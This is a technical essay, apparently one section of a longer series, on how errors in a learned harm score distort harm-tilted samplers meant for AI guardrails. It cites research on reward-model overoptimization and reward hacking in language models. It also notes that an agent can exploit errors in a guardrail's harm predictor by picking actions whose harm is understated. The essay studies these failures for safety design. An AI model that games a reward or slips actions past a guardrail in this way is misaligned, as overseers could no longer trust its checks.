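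Neither of the two papers trains a sampler on posterior times harm. The bandit experiment computes everything exactly, and the 2026 paper is a theoretical argument. LawZero's announcement of that paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), mentions proposed experiments to test the team's assumptions.

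## How errors in the harm score change what is sampled

A sampler that favours harmful hypotheses needs a harm score for every hypothesis it might draw. In practice, that score is an estimate ĥ of the true score h. When ĥ is part of the target, even a perfectly trained sampler reproduces the errors in ĥ.

### From the score to the sample

Suppose the intended target is π(θ) ∝ P(θ | D) exp(β h(θ)), but training uses π̂(θ) ∝ P(θ | D) exp(β ĥ(θ)). Write e(θ) = ĥ(θ) − h(θ) for the error. Dividing one target by the other gives

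π̂(θ)/π(θ) = exp(β e(θ)) / E_π[exp(β e)].

An error that is the same for every hypothesis cancels, so only differences between errors matter. If the error never exceeds ε in either direction, the numerator and the denominator both lie between exp(−βε) and exp(βε), so each hypothesis's probability is off by at most a factor of exp(2βε). The worst case is a rare hypothesis whose harm ĥ overestimates by ε while it underestimates the harm of all the others by ε.

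With β = 10, this factor is 2.7 for ε = 0.05, 7.4 for ε = 0.1 and about 400 for ε = 0.3. Using ĥ in place of h has much less effect on the average harm under the posterior, which changes by at most ε. For most hypotheses, the distortion is also smaller than the worst case. By Hoeffding's lemma, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to π̂ is at most β²ε²/2, which is 0.5 for β = 10 and ε = 0.1.

For the product target P(θ | D) h(θ), a relative error in a hypothesis's estimated harm score ĥ causes a similar relative error in its share of the samples. If ĥ is half the true score for one rare hypothesis and correct for the rest, that hypothesis gets about half its proper share. If every estimate is within a factor c of the truth, every share is within a factor c². The valve example from the last section, with posteriors of 90%, 9% and 1% and predicted harms of 0.1%, 2% and 90%, shows how differently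 the two targets respond to errors.

| Error in the score | Blocked pipe's share, product | Blocked pipe's share, tilt with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 98.8% |
| No fault scored 1.1% instead of 0.1% | 43% | 98.6% |
| Blocked pipe scored 80% instead of 90% | 75% | 96.7% |
| Blocked pipe scored 10% | 27% | 2.6% |
| Blocked pipe scored 0 | 0 | 1.0% |

The product is sensitive to errors in very low harm scores, where a small absolute error can multiply the score by ten. Such errors barely change the tilt, but large absolute errors change it a lot.

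### Missed dangers and false alarms

Suppose dangerous hypotheses have 0.1% of the posterior probability and a true score of 1, all the others have a true score of 0, and β = 10. The tilt multiplies the weight of any hypothesis scored 1 by exp(10), or about 22,026. The dangerous hypotheses then have a total weight of 0.001 × 22,026 = 22.0, against 0.999 for the harmless ones, so they make up 96% of the samples.

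| Score | Dangerous, scored 1 | Dangerous, scored 0 | Harmless, scored 1 | Harmless, scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96% | – | – | 4% |
| Half the dangerous ones scored 0 | 92% | 0.004% | – | 8% |
| 1% of the harmless ones scored 1 | 9% | – | 91% | 0.4% |

If ĥ wrongly gives half the dangerous hypotheses a score of 0, that half falls from 48% of the samples to 0.004%, or one draw in 24,000. Sampling from the plain posterior would produce one of them every 2,000 draws, which is 12 times as often.

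If ĥ instead wrongly gives 1% of the harmless hypotheses a score of 1, these false alarms outnumber the dangerous hypotheses ten to one, and the dangerous share falls to 9%. A stronger tilt can't raise that share above 9.1%, the proportion of dangerous hypotheses among those scored 1. The product target gives exactly this proportion, because when scores are only 0 or 1, it is the limit of the tilted target as the tilt grows stronger.

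These errors look alike in a table, but false alarms are much easier to discover. Anyone who can check a hypothesis properly will notice within a few draws that most of the sample is harmless, and will still find a dangerous hypothesis about once in 11 draws. The missed half leaves no such sign. Nearly all the draws are dangerous, as they should be, and they all belong to the half that ĥ recognises. Testing the score beforehand on 1,000 hypotheses from the posterior may not help either, since there is a 61% chance that the test includes none of the missed ones. (With a surrogate failure test, the correction factor had the same weakness.)

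A weaker tilt reduces both the damage from errors in the score and the benefit of tilting. To guarantee that errors of up to 0.1 change no hypothesis's share by more than a factor of two, β must be at most about 3.5. At that strength, even with a correct score, the dangerous hypotheses in this example would make up only 3% of the samples.

### Random errors in a fixed score

Errors can also be random across all hypotheses. Suppose ĥ equals h plus Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the noise for each hypothesis is fixed, as it is for a neural network that always returns the same output for the same input. Among hypotheses with the same true score, the tilt multiplies the noise distribution by exp(β × noise). The distribution stays normal with the same variance, but its mean shifts from 0 to βσ². The sampled hypotheses therefore have scores that are too high by βσ² on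 average, even though the errors average to zero under the posterior. With β = 10, the overstatement is 0.1 for σ = 0.1 and 0.9 for σ = 0.3.

The noise also multiplies the total weight of a large group of hypotheses by exp(β²σ²/2). If every group has the same noise, this factor cancels and the groups keep their correct shares. Otherwise, the tilt shifts share towards noisier groups. In the example above, if the scores of the dangerous hypotheses have noise of 0.1 and those of the harmless ones have noise of 0.3, the factors are 1.65 and 90, and the dangerous share falls from 96% to 29%. Swapping the two noise levels would raise it to 99.9%.

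A sampler like this samples hypotheses more often when their harm is hard to estimate. That may be useful for exploration, but nobody chose the amount of extra sampling, which depends on how the score was trained rather than on how much harm the hypotheses involve.

Even if the groups keep their correct shares, the sampler concentrates on a few members of each. The effective sample size formula implies that the tilt uses only a fraction exp(−β²σ²) of the hypotheses in a group, which is 37% for σ = 0.1 and about one in 8,100 for σ = 0.3. Groups with fewer than exp(β²σ²) members don't average out their noise, and their shares depend on whichever member has the most overstated score.

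Under the product target, zero-mean noise in ĥ doesn't change a large group's share of the samples, however large the noise is, provided that ĥ never becomes negative. This is because the group's weight depends on the average of ĥ, which is still correct.

### Noise that changes with every evaluation

Sometimes the score is random and varies each time it is evaluated. For example, a program might estimate the probability of disaster under a hypothesis by simulating it a few times and counting the disasters. Pseudo-marginal methods can handle this noise exactly. They run the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm with a random estimate in place of the target density, and require only that the estimate is non-negative and correct on average, up to a constant factor.

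Andrieu and Roberts (2009), in *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations*, compare two ways to run a Markov chain using estimates of the density. In the version that Mark Beaumont proposed for genetics in 2003, the chain keeps the density estimate for its current state until it accepts a move. In the other version, it draws fresh estimates for both states at every step. Beaumont's version converges to the right distribution, but drawing fresh estimates generally makes the chain converge to the wrong one. Keeping the estimate works because the state and the random numbers used to estimate its density can be treated as one larger state. The chain samples these larger states with probability proportional to the estimated density times the probability of the random numbers. Summing over the random numbers gives the average estimate, which is the true density.

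The estimates that the chain keeps are too high on average, because the chain tends to stay at points whose estimates came out too high by chance. This slows the chain but doesn't bias the distribution it samples. *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo for intractable target distributions* (2018) notes that less noisy density estimates usually give more precise results but take more computation.

For the product target, a single simulated run per evaluation is enough in principle, because a score of 1 if the run ends in harm and 0 if it doesn't equals h on average. The same estimate would badly distort the tilt. For example, suppose two hypotheses have equal posteriors and a 50% probability of harm, but that probability is known exactly for one and estimated from a single run for the other. With β = 10, the first has a weight of exp(10 × 0.5) = 148. The second has an average weight of (1 + 22,026)/2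 = 11,014, so it gets 99% of the samples. Averaging 100 runs per evaluation reduces its share to 53%.

One better way to estimate the tilt's weight is to draw a whole number K from a Poisson distribution with mean β, run the simulation K times, and use 1 if every run ends in harm and 0 otherwise. The average of this estimate is exp(β(h − 1)), which is proportional to exp(βh), so a pseudo-marginal chain that uses it samples the exact tilt. When β = 10, each evaluation takes ten runs on average.

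Physicists met the problem of noise in the logarithm of the density when they simulated atoms whose energies came from another random simulation. The density is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), so noise in the energy acts like noise in βĥ. Ceperley and Dewing, in *The Penalty Method for Random Walks with Uncertain Energies*, assume that each estimate ℓ of the difference in log density between two states has fresh Gaussian noise with variance s². They accept a move with probability

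min(1, exp(ℓ − s²/2)).

The noise makes exp(ℓ) too large on average by a factor of exp(s²/2), and the penalty s²/2 removes this excess. The chain then provably samples the exact target, however large the noise.

They tested the method on a density with two peaks separated by a dip one tenth as high. With s = 2, ignoring the noise gave a much smoother density than the true one, while applying the penalty recovered the correct shape. *The Coupled Electron-Ion Monte Carlo Method*, which applies the penalty to quantum simulations, also warns that ignoring the noise biases the results and that the bias grows with the noise.

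If each evaluation of the harm score has fresh noise with standard deviation σ, comparing two hypotheses gives s² = 2β²σ². Without noise, the chain would always accept a move between two equally probable hypotheses. With β = 10, it accepts the move 48% of the time if σ = 0.1 and only 3% if σ = 0.3. Ceperley and Dewing nevertheless found that many quick, noisy steps can be more efficient than a few accurate ones. The serious complication is that s² is unknown, differs from move to move, and is harder to estimate than the difference between the scores.

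Neither method helps when a learned score always makes the same error on the same hypothesis. The chain then has no noise to average over, so both methods sample the target defined by ĥ. Correcting the error requires new information about h.

### Tilting a language model by a learned reward

The best evidence on tilting by an imperfect score comes from language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. To keep it from straying too far, they subtract a penalty for the divergence from the original model π₀. The training objective is

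E_π[r̂] − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀),

where r̂ is the learned reward. If π_β is the distribution proportional to π₀ exp(β r̂), and Z(β) is its normalising constant, the objective equals

(1/β) (log Z(β) − KL(π‖π_β)).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is best when π = π_β, so the optimum is exactly an exponential tilt of the original model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) credits this observation to Korbak and others in 2022 and traces the mathematics to information theory in the 1960s and 1970s. The original model corresponds to the posterior over hypotheses, and the learned reward corresponds to ĥ.

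A common shortcut is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Its divergence from the original model is about log N − (N − 1)/N. A softer version picks one of the N responses with probability proportional to exp(β r̂) and approaches the exact tilt as N grows.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to true quality as optimisation gets stronger. Because human judgements are expensive, they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels. As optimisation against a small model increased, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's own score kept climbing.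 With d for the square root of the divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

d(a − b d) for best-of-N, and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to N = 60,000. In their reinforcement learning runs, the divergence penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

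Gao and colleagues think the curve turns down mainly because the relation between the learned reward and the gold score changes as the samples move away from the training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary responses that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Independent Gaussian noise added to the gold score would not produce the downturn. If the noise has variance σ², a tilt of strength β raises the gold score by β times its variance v, and the noise by βσ². Only a fraction v/(v + σ²) of the apparent gain is then real, but the gold score never falls. The downturn therefore requires either another kind of noise or a change in the relation between the two scores.

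*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem, and that the reinforcement learning formula also fits them.

### Errors with heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a penalty on divergence reliably prevents a wrong reward from doing damage. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.) They write the learned reward as the true utility plus an error, and show that the answer depends on the error's tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

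When the reward has a heavy tail, a model can gain a very large average reward with almost no divergence from the original model. Suppose the probability that the reward exceeds t is 1/t². Responses with rewards above a million then have probability 10⁻¹². Raising this probability to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to the average reward and requires a divergence of only about 0.00015. With a standard normal reward, the same gain would require a divergence of 50. The altered model behaves like the original except once in 100,000 responses, so its average utility need not improve. Under suitable conditions, keeping only responses with rewards above a high threshold need not improve average utility either, because nearly all the highest rewards come from large errors.

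If the error has a light tail and is independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues think the error and utility are probably not independent in practice.

They also tested two open reward models. On 16,000 responses from a chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. An automated search found strings with higher rewards, but the chat model was very unlikely to write them. Using the best string 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These reward models therefore showed little sign of heavy tails, and the catastrophe cannot happen if the reward is bounded.

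### What the average error leaves out

More recent work measures how the damage depends on the size of the error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from an inequality that applies to any sampler π built from an original distribution π₀:

average error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²(π‖π₀)) × root-mean-square error under π₀.

The chi-squared divergence thus determines how much larger the error can be when a score is used away from where someone checked it. In the false-alarm example, the root-mean-square error of ĥ under the posterior is 0.1, and the factor multiplying it is 9.5 for the distribution that the sampler actually produces. The average error among the samples is therefore at most 0.95, and its actual value is 0.91.

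They prove that best-of-N can get worse as the number of samples N grows. In the worst case, its loss grows in proportion to √N times the root-mean-square error, until it reaches the range of the reward. Their method penalises the chi-squared divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The optimal weights are then linear in the score above a cutoff and zero below it, which makes the target close to the product P(θ | D) h(θ). With a well-chosen penalty, this method achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee, up to a constant. In some cases, the exponential tilt misses this guarantee at every tilt strength.

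Root-mean-square error under π₀ says little about how an error will behave under a strong tilt. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use a measure that takes tilt strength into account:

(1/β) log E_π₀[exp(β × error²)].

At β = 0 this quantity is the mean squared error, and as β grows it approaches the largest squared error anywhere. For the false alarms it is 0.01 at β = 0 and 0.54 at β = 10. Aminian and colleagues find that a poor reward model degrades soft best-of-N less than ordinary best-of-N.

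Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, compare exponential and linear weights directly. Exponential weights are better at finding rare high scorers, but they amplify errors in the score. Linear weights resist the errors but stop improving early. Their compromise has a parameter α between 1 and 2:

weight = (1 + (α − 1) β r̂)^(1/(α − 1)).

The weighting function becomes exponential as α approaches 1 and is linear at α = 2. With β = 10, a response scored 1 gets 22,026 times the weight of one scored 0 under the exponential, 36 times at α = 1.5 and 11 times at α = 2. The method sets α for each prompt from the spread of the top scores. The weights are closer to linear when many responses score near the maximum and closer to exponential when high scores are rare. Hsu and colleagues call the first case a heavy tail, but Kwa uses that term in a different sense.

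The tests used mathematics and multiple-choice questions with checkable answers, with up to 1,024 responses per question. Accuracy under best-of-N and its soft version typically rose and then fell, while the predicted reward kept rising. Accuracy levelled off under linear weights, and under the compromise it generally reached a higher peak without the later decline.

However, changing the formula for the weights can't solve the problem of missed dangers. When scores are only 0 or 1, all that matters is the ratio of the weight for a 1 to the weight for a 0. With linear weights and β = 10, missing a dangerous hypothesis reduces its chance of being sampled by a factor of only about 11, but correctly scored dangerous hypotheses get only 1.1% of the samples. Raising that share to 96% takes a ratio of about 22,000 under any formula. Hsu and colleagues' rule calls for exponential weights when dangerous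 hypotheses are rare, but those weights also cause the largest drop in a missed hypothesis's chance of being sampled.

### Choosing the tilt strength

If true quality rises and then falls, one can look for the peak. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They state a theorem that, as the tilt strengthens, the average true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their algorithm uses this structure to find the best tilt strength, given some true rewards to compare with.

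The theorem is too general as stated, because it allows any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose predicted rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true reward is 1 for predictions between 0.9 and 0.99 or above 0.9999, and 0 elsewhere. The average true reward is 0.09 without a tilt, 0.66 at β = 40, 0.10 at β = 1,000 and almost 1 at β = 100,000. It therefore has two turning points as β increases. For exponential tilts, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the predicted reward rises. This assumption seems reasonable for many reward models, but somebody has to check it before trusting the first peak.

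Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September, relate the useful amount of tilting to the amount of training data. In their model, responses have independent Gaussian true rewards with standard deviation σ, and the reward model learns from M comparisons between pairs. If the tilted distribution has a divergence of at most K from the original, the true gain is at most

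σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K holds for any Gaussian score. The limit from M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest. A divergence much above log(pM) therefore adds risk without adding any possible gain. Since the logarithm grows slowly, raising M from 600 to 300,000 with p = 1 raises the limit by only 37%.

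Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using both best-of-N and explicit exponential tilting. The best gold score grew roughly as √log M under both methods, and this fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost equally well, so the evidence there supports slow growth more strongly than it supports the square root.

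### Where harm scores differ from rewards

The target has the same formula in both cases, so the factor exp(2βε), the shift of βσ² and the bias towards noisy scores are also the same. A harm score will probably also be least accurate on the hypotheses to which a tilt gives more weight, because strange and catastrophic hypotheses are rare in any training set drawn from the posterior.

A harm score that is a probability never exceeds 1, so it can't have Kwa's heavy tails, and a tilt can multiply the weight of one hypothesis relative to another by at most exp(β). A score that counts deaths or money lost has no such limit. The bound gives the product target little protection, because a score near zero can still remove a dangerous hypothesis from the sample.

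A bounded score does not prevent overoptimization either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward as a mixture of a true part and a spurious part, and the tilt amplifies both. Suppose ĥ gives a score of 0.8 to the dangerous 0.1% of hypotheses, 1 to one hypothesis in a million that is harmless but described in alarming words, and 0 to the rest. Dangerous hypotheses then make up 74% of the samples at β = 10 and 95% at β = 20, but their share falls to 71% at β = 30 and 4% at β = 50.

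The purposes also differ, because a chatbot needs only one good response, whereas a search for dangerous hypotheses is supposed to find all the important kinds. The experiments on rewards measure the average true score of the samples, which barely falls when the samples miss a kind. In the worked example, this average fell only from 96% to 92% when ĥ missed half the dangerous hypotheses. Gold-score curves are therefore good evidence about false alarms but poor evidence about misses.

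However, a false alarm in a search does less damage than an overrated chatbot response. The chatbot's user receives the response, but a guardrail can check an overrated hypothesis before acting on it. This check requires a way to estimate harm other than ĥ. Without one, the false alarm may block a safe action.

The guardrail also faces a selection effect that a reward model does not. Tilting hypotheses toward high ĥ selects overestimates of harm, while an agent that looks for an action the guardrail will allow selects underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to correct conservatively for the errors of a learned harm predictor and ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in it. An agent doesn't need to understand the predictor to benefit from its errors. If the agent has 100 possible actions with the same true harm, and the estimates have independent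 Gaussian errors with standard deviation 0.1, the predictor understates the harm of the safest-looking action by 0.25 on average.

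## Retraining the harm score and correcting its errors

Correcting the harm score takes new information about the true harm h, and the obvious place to get it is the samples. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) describes such a loop for the flow networks of an earlier section. An inner loop trains the sampler on an estimated reward, and an outer loop measures the true reward of the objects it proposes and retrains the estimate. *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (2024) gives the steps for one version:

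1. Train the estimated score on all the results so far.
2. Train the sampler on the estimated score.
3. Draw a batch of candidates, get their true scores, and add the results to the data.

In biology the true score can come from a laboratory test, but for hypotheses about harm it would have to come from a slow simulation or a panel of experts, called the judge here.

### Three regions over five rounds

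Suppose harmless hypotheses have 99.9% of the posterior probability and start with a score of 0.5, which is a false alarm. Dangerous hypotheses of a recognised kind have 0.05% of the probability and a correct score of 1. Equally dangerous hypotheses of another kind also have 0.05%, but their score is 0. The tilt strength β is 10, and the judge checks 100 draws per round. Retraining moves the score of each of these three regions halfway to the checked result, but leaves it unchanged if the round contains no draws from that region.

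| Round | Score of harmless region | Harmless share | Recognised danger | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 93% | 7% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 52% | 48% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 24% | 76% | 0.003% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 14% | 86% | 0.004% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 11% | 89% | 0.004% |

The loop keeps sampling the false alarm and so corrects it quickly. The missed danger almost certainly keeps its score of 0, since the chance that any of the 500 checks reaches it is 1.4%. With 500 draws from the plain posterior, that chance would be 22%. The average error on the checked samples falls from 0.47 to 0.003, so anyone who judges the score by its own samples would think retraining had worked.

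If the loop continued, the missed danger would turn up about once in 24,000 checks, or 240 rounds. One draw would start the correction by raising the score to 0.5 and the region's share to 0.6%, which gives the next round nearly an even chance of drawing it again. A second draw would raise the share to 7%. Under the product target P(θ | D) ĥ(θ), a score of 0 would keep the region out of the samples permanently.

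The recognised danger makes the problem worse because most of the draws go to it. If there were no recognised danger, correcting the false alarm would return the sampler to the plain posterior. *GFlowNet Foundations* notes that a well-trained flow network samples from all the modes of its reward, which is useful for exploration. But the network is trained on the estimated reward, which has no mode at a danger scored 0.

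The example assumes that checks in one region don't affect scores in other regions. A real score is usually a single neural network, so a check can also change the scores of similar hypotheses, making them more or less accurate.

### Feedback from one side only

Lenders have the same problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that a model that helps decide who gets a loan can end up with training data that contain only approved loans. Learning theorists call this apple tasting, because a taster learns nothing about the apples left untasted. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies the formal version, in which the learner sees the true label only after predicting 1. *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines a class of prediction rules as learnable in this setting if some algorithm's average excess error tends to zero.

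Whether a learner escapes depends on what it can infer about the unchecked cases from the checked ones. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, study an algorithm that always picks the option with the best current estimate. The algorithm can get stuck if there is a decoy, an alternative account of the rewards that is right about the option it favours, even though that option is not the best. It then has a positive probability of choosing the decoy's option forever. If no decoy exists, the algorithm's total loss grows only logarithmically with time.

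In round 5 of the example, the score is close to a decoy because it is nearly accurate for everything the sampler draws but inaccurate for the rest. The tilted sampler is not fully greedy, so it gets stuck for about 24,000 checks rather than forever.

Slivkins and colleagues mention that the greedy algorithm succeeds when there are two options whose average rewards add up to a known total. Here, the equivalent of that total would be an independent figure for the average harm, perhaps from accident records. If that figure were 0.1% and the recognised dangers accounted for only 0.05%, the gap would show that some harm had been missed.

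A second kind of runaway feedback occurs when past counts determine where to look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that sends an officer to one of two districts each day, with probabilities proportional to the crimes recorded so far. If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, all the visits eventually go to the second, though its correct share, in proportion to the crime rates, would be 52.4%. If residents' reports get half the weight and reflect the true rates, the model's formula gives the second district 53.6% of visits, so an independent source of data removes most of the error here but not all of it.

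Ensign and colleagues fix the problem by weighting each discovered crime in inverse proportion to how often the police visit the district. A harm score that predicts the result of each check already estimates a rate rather than a count, so it shouldn't have the same runaway feedback. The weighting also can't help in a region with no checks, because there are no results to weight.

### A loop that converges

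Some adaptive samplers provably correct themselves. Booth proposed the best-known one in 1985 for particles moving through matter, and *A Markov Chain Perspective on Adaptive Monte Carlo Algorithms* (Desai and Glynn, 2001) explains it clearly. The method starts with a guess v of the value function, the probability of eventual failure from each state. It builds a step-by-step sampler from v, simulates many runs from every state, averages the weighted results to get a new v, and repeats the process.

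On the four-state walk from the section on the zero-variance distribution, the failure probability from state 1 is 0.011. Suppose the first guess is 0.1, about nine times too high. A single run then has a relative error of 78%, and the average of 100 runs has an error of about 8%. If that average becomes the new guess, a single run has an error of about 2% and the average of 100 runs about 0.2%. A third round reduces the average's error to about 0.007%, and each later round divides it by about 33. Plain simulation would need about 20 billion runs to match the third round.

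The errors shrink this fast because a bad guess adds no bias and a better one makes the next round less noisy. *Adaptive importance sampling on discrete Markov chains* (Baggerly, Cox and colleagues, 1999) established exponential convergence for chains with discrete states. *Exponential convergence of adaptive importance sampling estimators for Markov chain expectations* (Meester, 2018) extended the result to most of the problems for which Awad and colleagues had shown that a zero-variance Markov sampler exists.

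Meester's proof has two parts. When the guess is close to the truth, the variance of a run is at most a constant times the squared error of the guess, so averaging enough runs shrinks the error. Any starting guess has at least a one in four chance of getting close to the truth within two rounds.

The guesses can fail to converge even if the true solution reproduces itself and the guesses keep coming near it. In Desai and Glynn's counterexample, the error usually halves at each step but occasionally jumps back to 1. If the chance of a jump after j halvings is 1/j, the error gets arbitrarily close to zero but still jumps back infinitely often.

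Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja, in *Adaptive Importance Sampling Technique for Markov Chains Using Stochastic Approximation*, update the guess after every step instead of after a batch of runs. When the simulation moves from y to y′ at a cost c, the new guess is

v(y) ← (1 − a) v(y) + a (c + v(y′)) p(y′ | y)/g(y′ | y),

where g(y′ | y) is the sampler's current probability for the move and a sets the size of the update. The last factor is the weight of a single step, which is much less variable than a product of weights along a whole path. If a shrinks at a suitable rate, v converges to the true value function with probability 1.

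The method was tested on customers passing through two queues in a row. The probability that the total number waiting reaches 12 before the queues empty is 1.47 × 10⁻¹¹, and the method found it in half a second. Booth's method and the cross-entropy method, both started from the nominal distribution, had not converged after two hours. In 385 million runs of the cross-entropy method, the total never reached 12. Booth's method had learned to avoid the empty state but not to reach 12, and a single run went on for 8.9 billion steps without ending.

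Both methods succeeded when they started from a sampler that makes the queues grow. But with a threshold of 50 customers, the cross-entropy method's estimate was still about half the true probability after an hour, even though its computed error was very small.

### Which conditions fail for estimated harm

The convergence proofs rest on conditions that a harm-weighted sampler meets only in part.

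| Condition | When harm is only estimated |
|---|---|
| The user knows the nominal probabilities | Holds up to a constant, if the prior and likelihood are explicit |
| The simulation reveals the true cost of each step | Fails without a judge |
| The sampler rules out no move that matters | Holds for the tilt, but fails for the product if a dangerous hypothesis has a score of 0 |
| The simulation keeps returning to every state | Holds for the tilt in principle, but may take far too many checks |
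| The fitted function can represent the true values | Unknown |

The lack of true harm values matters most. If the same algorithm uses ĥ instead, it converges just as fast, but to the average of ĥ. In the three-region example, that average is 0.05%, half the true average harm.

A reliable judge supplies the true harm only of the hypotheses it checks. On a Markov chain, information about a distant failure spreads backwards from state to state, as it does through the flows of partial hypotheses. But a complete hypothesis has no next state, so its harm can only be learned by checking it directly or inferred from similar hypotheses that have been checked.

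The starting values also helped in the queueing test. Ahamed and colleagues started every intermediate state at 0.1, which is far too high for most of them. Most of the initial errors were therefore overestimates, which a loop corrects by itself. A harm score could likewise start high for unfamiliar hypotheses and come down only after checks, though this would use many checks on harmless hypotheses.

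### Dividing out the tilt

Some errors need no new information to correct. The sampler multiplied the posterior by exp(βĥ), a factor that anyone can compute for each draw, so giving each draw a weight of exp(−βĥ) cancels it. The posterior average of any quantity q is then approximately

Σ q(θᵢ) exp(−βĥ(θᵢ)) / Σ exp(−βĥ(θᵢ)).

Errors in ĥ cancel too, because the same wrong number appears in the target and in the weight. For this to work, the weight has to use the version of ĥ that the sampler was trained on, not the retrained one. The cancellation also assumes that the sampler reproduces its target accurately. If it doesn't, the weights have to use the sampler's own probabilities.

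The cost is a smaller effective sample size, which is about N divided by

E_P[exp(βĥ)] × E_P[exp(−βĥ)],

with both averages under the posterior. In the three-region example, once the false alarm is gone, this product is 12. So 1,200 tilted draws are worth about 100 draws from the posterior, roughly the number that fall outside the recognised danger.

The same weights can also be used in retraining, so that the score fits the posterior instead of the tilted samples. The weights don't supply missing draws in either use. If a judge provides the true harm of all 1,200 draws, the weighted average will typically be close to 0.05%, because about 95% of such batches contain no missed danger. As with a missed failure mode, nothing in the batch shows that half the harm is absent.

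When samples are drawn from the product target, dividing each of the judge's results by ĥ and averaging gives the correction factor of Dubourg and colleagues. This factor corrects for false alarms, but it can still miss harmful samples that ĥ scores near zero.

### Choosing the tilt strength

A hypothesis with a score of 0 gets only a share of the draws left over from the recognised dangers. The next table shows the effect on the two dangerous regions in the example, again with the false alarm corrected.

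| Tilt strength β | Share of draws on recognised danger | Draws per recognised danger | Draws per missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 7% | 14 | 2,100 |
| 7.6 | 50% | 2 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 92% | 1.1 | 24,000 |
| 15 | 99.9% | 1 | 3.3 million |

With moderate tilting, at β = 5, the sampler finds recognised dangers 138 times as often as the posterior does, and missed ones only 7% less often. Beyond β = 7.6, recognised dangers become almost no more frequent, while missed ones become exponentially rarer. It therefore seems better to fix the share of draws that have high scores, perhaps at half, and to adjust β after each retraining, because a fixed β can become much too strong as the false alarms disappear.

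A cap on the score protects against extreme overestimates. In the last section's example of a harmless hypothesis with alarming wording, the dangerous share fell to 4% at β = 50. Capping every score at 0.8, the score of the dangerous hypotheses, would raise that share to 99.9%. A cap doesn't help with missed dangers, which need a floor on the score. Under the product target, raising all scores below 0.01 to 0.01 would let the sampler draw the missed region about once in 2,100 attempts instead of never.

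### Adding the score's uncertainty

A score learned from limited data becomes less certain further from those data. *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (2022) uses this uncertainty to guide exploration. It can be estimated by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ. The sampler's reward can then be an upper confidence bound, ĥ + κσ, where ĥ is the learned score, σ is the estimated uncertainty and κ sets the weight given to σ.

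In the three-region example, suppose the missed danger and 1% of the harmless region both have a score of 0 with an uncertainty of 0.5. With κ = 1 and β = 10, the missed danger turns up about once in 180 draws instead of once in 24,000. Only about 11% of the draws go to the unfamiliar harmless hypotheses.

This turns misses into false alarms, which the loop can correct, but only where the estimated uncertainty σ is large. Networks trained on the same data can all confidently assign zero harm to the same dangerous hypothesis. In that case σ is also close to zero, so the sampler treats that hypothesis as it did before the change.

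*Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) applies a similar idea to a sampler's uncertainty about its choices. This can help the sampler find high-scoring regions that training has not reached, but it doesn't correct the score.

### Reserving some checks for untilted draws

Taking some draws from the plain posterior requires no estimate of uncertainty. As with a defensive mixture, every plausible hypothesis can still be drawn, but these draws find rare ones only at the plain-simulation rate. If half the checks go to untilted draws, the missed danger turns up about once in 4,000 checks. This helps more in a retraining loop than in a single estimate, because one discovery raises the score and the tilted half of the draws then finds the rest.

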